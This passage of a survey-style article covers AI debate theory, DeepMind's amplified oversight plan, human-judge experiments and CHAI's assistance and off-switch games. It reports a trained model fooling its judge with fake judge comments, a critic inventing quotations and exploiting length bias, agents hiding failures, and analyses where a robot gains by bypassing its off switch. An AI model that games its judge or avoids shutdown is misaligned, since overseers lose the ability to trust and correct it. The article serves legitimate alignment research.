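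However, an estimator can hide one large error in many small ones. Suppose a true claim depends on all ten of its subclaims, and the estimator says there is an 80 per cent chance that exactly one is false. The claim still gets 20 per cent, but each subclaim gets 92 per cent, which is only 8 points too low. The theorem therefore requires the honest prover to have a stable argument. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

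probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. If a claim is true when most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did, about a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4. To keep giving this claim a probability of 20 per cent, the estimator would have to be wrong by at least 20 percentage points about some of the studies.

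If the prover has no stable argument, it tends to lose even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. But it seriously limits debate in mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof, so they suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

The theorem has other limits. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proven bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one. The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and became co-authors of the paper.

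The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). One debater again splits a claim into subclaims. The other can either win the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim to challenge.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and a debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so challenging one at random will find an error at least a quarter of the time. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error could reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The opponent can therefore reject that argument as too sensitive to a single error.

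If the debate goes down three levels like this, each with a ρ of 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Running 300 debates would catch it more than 99 per cent of the time, whereas checking the whole bottom level would involve 970,299 items.

This method's guarantee holds for each question, while prover-estimator debate's holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using its answers without knowing how they are produced.

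In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that debate is not necessary. They doubt that developers can count on having two equally able AI systems, at least one of which is truthful. They show that a person can check the work of a single system if a few wrong answers would not change its conclusion. If a false conclusion requires at least 5 per cent of the supporting answers to be wrong, checking 90 of them at random will find an error 99 per cent of the time. But their method needs an exact description of the whole calculation in advance, which would be hard to write for a legal contract.

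### What the theorems assume about the judge

| Method | Debaters' computing power | What the judge has to do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | Check the end of one line of argument | Both sides play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Limited | Answer a fixed number of small questions | A debater can write out the full reasoning |
| Prover-estimator debate | Limited, but more for the estimator | Answer the last small question | The honest prover has a stable argument |
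| Li and colleagues' method | Limited | Answer the last small question in each debate | The honest debater has a stable argument |

All four methods rely on the judge to get the small questions right. The mathematics of the last three treats human judgement as an oracle, which gives a fixed answer to any question, and defines the correct conclusion by those answers. If people are consistently wrong about the small questions, even a debate that works perfectly will give them a wrong answer to the large one.

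Random mistakes are easier to correct than shared biases. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each person is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer of three people is right 97 per cent of the time. Asking more people does not correct a bias they all share. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit judges' biases, which it calls judge hacking.

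CHAI's criticisms of human feedback therefore also apply to the judge in a debate. Li and colleagues' result gives theorists a reason to address them, because it means going beyond stable arguments requires assumptions about how people judge. CHAI's models of human error could be a starting point, though nobody has shown that they would help.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can stay honest, follow the rules and still reveal information they should not. A debate may therefore need monitoring even when it produces the right answer.

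### What better oversight leaves unsolved

Amplified oversight addresses specification gaming, where training rewards the wrong thing, but not goal misgeneralisation, where the AI system learns the wrong goal even though training rewards the right thing. For example, a coding system could learn either to write good code or to get its code deployed. Even perfect feedback on its work can't show which goal it has learned, unless training gives it a chance to skip the review.

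Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, told Filan that another part of it, robust training, is aimed at this problem. Developers would look for situations in which the system might misbehave and train it on those too. Amplified oversight could help them judge its behaviour in these situations, but they would have to find them first. Albanie also expects amplified oversight to be "extraordinarily expensive", so developers will need to learn as much as possible from each judgement.

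Another limit is that an AI system may have good reasons it can't put into words. After studying millions of medical scans, it might recognise a disease from a pattern that has no name. In a debate, it could lose to an opponent with a neat but false explanation. Shah and colleagues write that oversight should take such reasons into account, but they do not explain how debate would do this. Prover-estimator debate may help a little, because the estimator can doubt a claim without saying what is wrong with it.

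Shah and colleagues also leave open what people's role should be. They want to keep people involved in training, testing and monitoring, but AI systems could imitate some human judgements, or take them over as people come to trust the systems. If an AI system answered the last question in a debate, the theorems would guarantee a conclusion based on that system's judgement, and people would need a separate reason to trust that judgement.

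### Why DeepMind prefers debate to weak supervision

Another approach is to accept that feedback is flawed and hope that a capable AI system learns what people meant. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. For example, a system trained by raters who overvalue long answers would still learn to value quality alone. Developers would try to encourage this by changing the system's architecture or training.

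A system can fit the feedback better by predicting the raters' choices, including their mistakes, than by learning the truth. Something other than the feedback therefore has to make it learn the truth. Shah and colleagues write that researchers do not understand generalisation well enough to guarantee that it will.

Methods for finding the truth without human labels face a similar difficulty. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks inside a language model for a feature that has opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that arbitrary features can also meet this condition.

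Shah and colleagues prefer debate mainly because of its theoretical properties, which researchers can study before superhuman AI exists. That reason has become stronger, because the 2025 and 2026 theorems provide ways to deal with some obfuscated arguments. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a safety case based on debate also depends on whether training settles on a stable result and whether the AI systems explore enough strategies. A system trained by debate also still has to generalise to situations that no judge has seen.

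### Where the idea came from

Debate was one of three similar proposals published in 2018. Irving, Christiano and Amodei developed it at OpenAI, where Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei also proposed iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining an AI system's answers to easier ones, and the system then learns from the combined answers to handle harder questions. At DeepMind, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses RLHF to train AI assistants on simple tasks and then uses those assistants to help people judge harder ones.

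The mathematics of debate is older still. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer studied a similar contest in 1981, and Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers in 1997.

Amplified oversight therefore does not seem to have come from CHAI. Two of the researchers who proposed recursive reward modelling, Tom Everitt and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, also worked on the 2025 plan. Shah was still a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2018, and he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that DeepMind had an AGI safety team well before he joined. Another of the plan's core contributors, Brown-Cohen, has worked on much of the recent theory of debate.

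Researchers outside CHAI had also made the general diagnosis. Christiano and Amodei reported in 2017 that a robot hand had fooled its raters, and they and Irving designed debate for tasks that people cannot judge directly. CHAI researchers later worked out more precisely how such feedback goes wrong. For example, Lang and colleagues defined deceptive inflation in 2024. By then, DeepMind had been working on ways to help human judges for at least six years.

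There is better evidence that CHAI influenced the plan's treatment of bias, because the plan cites Shah's 2019 Berkeley paper on learning people's biases. But Shah and colleagues credit the more basic idea of inverting a model of human behaviour to a 2016 paper by Evans and colleagues.

When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to DeepMind, Shah named work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Since the question was about outside research, his answer doesn't show how much he, Dragan and the others brought with them from Berkeley.

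## Whether AI help makes human judges more accurate

The theorems about debate assume that the judge answers small questions correctly. It takes experiments to find out whether people judge more accurately with AI help, and the results depend heavily on what the help contains and what the judge was missing.

### Early results and hidden text

Researchers first studied AI-written critiques, which helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code in studies led by Saunders in 2022 and McAleese in 2024, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The AI critics also reported flaws that did not exist. Saunders's team found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

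In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve people's accuracy on hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. Many errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, also with the text hidden from the judge.

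In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), DeepMind researchers then used weak language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but not clearly more accurate than when they answered alone. The researchers warned that consultancy is easy to beat, because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50 per cent of the time, however much the adviser knew.

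Debate therefore helped mainly when the debaters had read something the judge had not. Suppose the question is why a character in a story left home, and the reason is in a paragraph hidden from the judge. A debater who quotes that paragraph has almost answered the question. If the judge can already read the story, the quotation adds much less. Some of the early gains probably came from finding evidence rather than from helping the judge reason about it.

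Finding evidence still helps against the hidden failures that Lang and colleagues studied, because an opponent could point to the command that discarded an error message. However, the opponent would need to see the full record of the agent's actions, and the rater would need to know that the opponent quoted it accurately.

### Which kinds of help improve fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), all at DeepMind at the time, tested many kinds of help on one realistic task. They asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Specially trained fact-checkers had already decided which sentences were accurate.

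The AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On its own, it was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Without help, people recruited online were right 75.1 per cent of the time, or 80.6 per cent when the researchers took the majority verdict on each sentence.

People could still contribute, because the assistant was much less accurate when its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the assistant was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Giving those sentences to people and keeping the assistant's verdicts on the rest, which the researchers call hybridisation, raised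 overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

They then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, each with a different group of raters. The table shows how often individual raters were right with some of these kinds of help.

| What raters saw | All uncertain sentences | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
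| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | – | – |

The 45 per cent figure is estimated from the others in its row. Only the combination of search results and quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped people a lot when the assistant was right, but made them much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance, and it persisted despite several on-screen warnings that the assistant could be mistaken and a bonus for accurate answers.

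This result complicates DeepMind's target for amplified oversight, because people who are shown an AI system's explanation may not understand it well enough to reject it. In this experiment, people judged better when they saw the evidence and had to draw their own conclusion.

Combining hybridisation with search results and quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, better than people or the AI alone. This is notable because AI help often doesn't achieve this. For example, CriticGPT, the code critic in McAleese's study, beat individual people, but a person working with it could not beat CriticGPT alone. Some of DeepMind's gain may have come from practice, though, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they reported results on.

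With practice, unaided raters from the same pool improved from 75.1 per cent accuracy on the full set to 82.7 per cent in a later round. Search results and quotations no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the assistant's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Hybridisation still worked, reaching 90.3 per cent. A developer who adopted the best form of help from the first experiments would therefore have had to keep testing whether it still helped.

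Showing raters two opposing outputs, a crude form of debate, avoided over-reliance on the assistant but did not make raters more accurate. However, nobody had trained the assistant to argue for both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as with any other kind of help, so many raters may have ignored the text.

### When people defer to the AI

Another way to test AI help is to compare the accuracy of people who get it with the accuracy they would get by copying the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. People answered alone, talked to an older OpenAI chatbot and answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually right, and the researchers had chosen the questions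 so that its own answer was correct on exactly three out of four.

Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying it every time. The half who had first read AI-written arguments for both answers finished at 73 per cent and the others at 69, a difference too small to be reliable. But on the questions the chatbot got wrong, reading both arguments made people more accurate.

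An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had a more encouraging result: people using a chatbot did better than both unaided people and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the chatbot when they didn't.

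That strategy can raise accuracy without any real oversight. Someone who knows 20 per cent of the answers and copies the rest from a chatbot that is right 75 per cent of the time will score 80 per cent, five points better than the chatbot. If the chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time, the same person beats it by only 0.2 points. The method stops being useful as AI systems improve, which is when developers most need oversight.

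People may also defer to explanations that nobody designed to persuade them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a test of 14 AI judges that handle images as well as text. Adding an ordinary explanation to a wrong answer lowered the judges' rejection rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and adding a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. The experiment had no human judges, but it suggests that an assistant could mislead a judge simply by making its answers sound reasonable.

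### Debate in front of people with mistaken beliefs

Debate is supposed to protect judges from a persuasive adviser by giving the adviser an opponent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. In each session, a judge decided whether a claim was true, questioned either one AI adviser or two opposing ones over three rounds, and decided again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

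| | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

The danger of a single adviser is clearest in the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges ended with the right answer in only 49 per cent of these sessions, and the figure was 40 per cent for judges with mainstream views. Debate was much safer for judges with mainstream views, who changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of all debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of all single-adviser (consultancy) sessions.

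This supports the proponents' main reply to worries about persuasion, which is that an opponent can expose a misleading argument. The sceptics can point out that debate's advantage over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance. The AI systems also had reference sources that the judges had not read, so part of the benefit could again have come from giving the judges more evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a test with no hidden sources. Its 507 human participants judged claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

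Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy among people who questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The gain looks large partly because the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A judge with 57.6 per cent accuracy would still give a training system the wrong verdict in more than four cases out of ten.

When the researchers pooled several people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, so a developer could discard less confident verdicts and keep a smaller, more reliable set.

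The researchers also tested whether people learned anything beyond the claim under debate. After a debate about one aspect of a topic, a separate group answered a question about another aspect and was right 58.4 per cent of the time. That is close to the score on the debated claims, but the sample was too small to rule out guessing.

### What happens when training uses debate

In all these human studies, researchers either used AI systems without further training or trained them to check facts. The researchers did not repeatedly train the systems to persuade the judges, so the results do not show how accurate judges would be once AI systems had learned to exploit their errors.

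Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate under this pressure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of people. The team, which included Rohin Shah and Jonah Brown-Cohen, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training, so they could use them to see when the judge was being fooled.

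In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The model soon learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions used tricks of this kind. The judge's analyses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

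In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Judge and solver both held up much better:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

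Debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the AI judge and the automatic check. After the peak, accuracy stayed high with a critic and declined without one. Kenton and colleagues care more about this second result, because a developer without correct answers to compare against could not tell when to stop.

The critic behaved less well than the theory of debate would suggest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it got more reward for attacking. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, since the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, which also limits how well an honest critic can explain a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

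The results got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting it to short replies. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations. In a similar 2026 study led by Wells, debate training raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms.

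Without training, debate helps some AI judges and harms others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles where the judge saw the whole problem. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the pairs, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs, judges checked less when a critic was present and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. One critique was as useful as a longer exchange.

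The mirror-life study's results were similarly uneven. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts in a group, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Developers therefore cannot assume that debate would have the same effect on a panel of AI judges as it has on people.

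### Imitating the gap between people and more capable AI

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know. They therefore have to create an artificial gap between the judge and the AI system, and each method reproduces only part of the real gap.

| How researchers create the gap | What the experiment can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a text from the judge | Whether debaters bring out facts the judge lacks | Reasons the judge could not follow even after reading them |
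| Use a weaker AI model as judge | How debate holds up over long training | Errors and biases particular to people |
| Use people who are not experts, and let experts supply the answers | How real people use and misuse help | Work that experts cannot check either |

DeepMind's fact-checking study belongs in the last row. In a talk called *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers described the setup as a sandwich, with the assistant better than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. The aim is for raters with an assistant to match the experts. The assistant was wrong about two in five of the uncertain sentences, so people had good reason to doubt it. Raters who had seen an AI system be right for months might check it less carefully, and they would have little practice at noticing a rare serious error.

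Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so human oversight of superhuman AI could fail in different ways. But they argue that if companies use each generation of AI to judge the next, a slightly weaker AI judge is a realistic model of future oversight. In that case the experiment is a good guide to one step of that process, but people would still need grounds to trust the first judge and every later one.

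Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that the success of alignment methods so far was not much evidence about the problems that originally worried him, such as AI systems making arguments that people struggle to follow. Models have become much more capable since then, which should make more realistic experiments possible but also makes them harder to run. Jain and colleagues expect that, as AI improves, expert answers good enough to mark the judges against will become harder to get.

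### Which failures the experiments test

The experiments with hidden text and reference sources are a fair test of whether debate can supply information that judges lack, and it mostly does. But those judges lacked knowledge of a story or a disease, while the people in CHAI's examples don't know what the AI system itself did. An agent can conceal its actions, and an opponent may have no way to discover them. An experiment closer to CHAI's examples would give a critic the agent's full record, show the rater only the summary, and use the rater's verdict to train both the agent and the critic.

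The results on systematic bias are mixed. Debate helped people with false beliefs, and reading both sides made people less likely to accept a chatbot's mistakes. But Kenton and colleagues' AI judge preferred longer answers, which is the best-known bias in human feedback, and the critic exploited this preference. The DeepMind plan is to correct biases that prove to be a problem in practice. This one did, and the researchers dealt with it manually.

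None of these experiments tests what happens when raters want different things. Every question had a correct answer, so pooling judges' verdicts cancelled some of their mistakes. If half the judges had wanted a blunt answer and half a gentle one, pooling their verdicts would have chosen a winner without making anyone more accurate. The COVID-19 study did recruit people who disagreed, but about facts the researchers could look up.

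The studies also leave open whether AI help changes what judges want. The researchers measured beliefs about facts, usually within minutes of the conversation. A single adviser talked some judges out of right answers, which shows how easily an assistant can sway people, and the debate results show that an opponent reduces the damage. But two assistants arguing over whether a city should favour quiet streets or busy ones might both shift what a judge values, and a test of accuracy would not detect it. Researchers could look for such shifts by asking judges about their priorities before and after months of working with an assistant.

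### What DeepMind has said since the plan

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the amplified oversight team was putting most of its effort into debate experiments, which were still unpublished. The paper by Kenton and colleagues appeared the following month. They concluded that evidence helps human raters a lot, while the AI's reasoning and confidence can lead people to trust it too much.

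Shah and Farquhar highlighted three achievements: research on keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable, so that people and software can monitor it; DeepMind's policy on severe risks; and the technical plans themselves. Amplified oversight was not among them. Shah and Farquhar also said that the team used to prefer methods that might scale to superhuman AI, and tended to avoid day-to-day problems with Gemini. It now does more work on current models, partly because near-future versions of Gemini might carry out AI research. Their update describes monitors and probes in working systems, but does not report that DeepMind has used debate to train a released model.

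Shah had earlier told Wiblin that, for the medium term, he expected DeepMind to argue that Gemini is safe from misalignment mainly on the basis of control, meaning safeguards that should limit the harm even if the model is misaligned. He also said his team found it harder to build known safety measures into Gemini than to think of new ones. Debate training would be demanding to add, since it took more steps than the ordinary method to reach its best accuracy and required carefully balancing the solver and critic. Kenton and colleagues want to try it next on tasks with no automatic check, where the developer would have to rely on the judge.

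## The remedy CHAI proposed: AI that stays uncertain about the goal

Amplified oversight is meant to make feedback more accurate, but the AI is still trained to maximise that feedback. CHAI researchers instead proposed assistance games, in which an AI system tries to achieve what a person wants without knowing at first what that is. The system treats whatever the person says or does as evidence of what they want.

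### Who knows what

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the model. Stuart Russell was a co-author. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Both try to maximise the total reward over time.

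Researchers could already infer people's rewards from their behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning. But a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own might see someone making coffee and want coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game it wants the person to have coffee. The older methods also assume that people act as they would if the robot weren't there, so they don't account for people changing their behaviour to teach it.

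In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48, a person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers a preference for paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. A person who makes one of each gets only 1.00, but a robot that expects to learn from this can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching and learning need no separate rewards, because both raise the shared reward.

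*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot learns less from people who act as though they were alone. For example, a robot might think a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. If filling the kettle is the only sensible first step for either drink, seeing the person do it won't change those odds, however rational the person is.

In RLHF, a policy can score well by fooling the rater, whereas in an assistance game a thumbs up matters only as evidence about θ, which represents what the user wants. If a chatbot claims that a failed booking went through and the user approves, the user still has no flight, and an assistant that knows the claim was false learns nothing from the approval. But to use people's behaviour as evidence, the assistant needs some model of how that behaviour depends on what they want.

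*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the DeepMind paper that proposed recursive reward modelling, credits the assistance model with important insights but objects that it leaves out important details. In an efficient solution, the person might simply transmit θ to the robot, which could then learn what to do through ordinary reinforcement learning. The hard part is finding a way for people to communicate θ.

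### When a robot gains from an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this model to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot considering an action can take it immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −20 if not, and the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they want it. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting for their decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because they stop the action whenever they don't want it. The table also shows the results for a person who makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time.

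| Robot's confidence that the person wants the action | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Waiting is never worse than acting if the person never errs, but with the fallible person, the robot does better to ignore the off switch once it is more than about 94.7 per cent confident.

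Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution:

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here μ is the action's expected value, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures the robot's uncertainty. S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If lightning might switch the robot off, S is zero because lightning doesn't depend on the action's value, so the robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

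Sometimes the robot should ignore the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Designers can make a robot more obedient by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but this also makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

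Later work varied the assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is only partly rational, a robot must be uncertain about what they want, or it will disable the switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the AI have different information, the AI can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. For example, an assistant might be able to test a script but not show anyone the result. If it ran the scripts that passed and asked only about the rest, the person would know to be careful whenever it asked. That can work out better for both than asking every time, but the assistant sometimes acts without permission.

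### Asking when the answer matters

In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance with reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In reward learning, one part of the system works out what the person wants and another part acts on the result. An assistant does both together, so its plans can include finding out more about what the person wants. Shah explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL in 2022 with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office.

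The robot doesn't know whether Alice wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. It can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. Suppose the right pie is worth 12 and a wrong one nothing. A guess is worth 4 on average, while asking is worth 12 minus the annoyance to her. The robot should therefore ask if the annoyance counts for less than 8.

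For the same reason, the assistant doesn't ask pointless questions. A system whose only job was to learn everything about Alice's preferences might ask where she would hide if aliens landed. If the answer would be worth 1,000 during a landing, but the chance of one is one in a million, asking is worth 0.001, so an assistant can wait to ask until a landing seems likely.

An assistant can also learn and help during the same task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients, the assistant can infer that she is baking and fetch the mixing bowl. Under reward learning, it would first watch her make a whole cake and then help the next time.

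An ideal assistant needs a lot of computation because it has to keep a probability for every goal the person might have, update all of them as it watches, and plan for what it may learn later. Twenty yes-or-no preferences allow about a million possible goals, and 40 allow about a trillion. θ becomes a hidden part of the state of the world, and problems with hidden states are notoriously hard to solve. Shah said that the paper covered only whether an ideal assistant would behave well, not how to build one.

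The theory has since made some progress. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first algorithms that provably learn efficiently when a person and an assistant play an assistance game repeatedly. They measure success by how close the pair comes to the best joint strategy.

### An assistant that helps people build houses

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on small grids with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, 2025) moved to Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. When either of them places or removes a block, the pair gains a point if the building gets closer to the blueprint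 and loses one if it gets further away.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next moves. A search procedure, adapted from the one DeepMind developed for Go and chess, then uses those predictions to choose what to do.

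The researchers compared it with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicted what a person would do next and did it when confident, much as a coding assistant completes a line. The other had further training to imitate an expert human helper. All three worked with a simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
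|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house several times, with and without help. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections, removing the other wrong blocks after someone broke one or two.

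This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. It is much weaker evidence for replacing RLHF, because the researchers did not train an RLHF assistant for comparison. They thought raters would find it too hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The experiment also didn't test for deception, and the training program could check every block against the blueprint.

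Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. This would reward the assistant for asking clarifying questions. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge has the task description. But it could still fool the judge, as the solver did in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as the goal, which would avoid that problem to the extent that the tests cover what the user wants.

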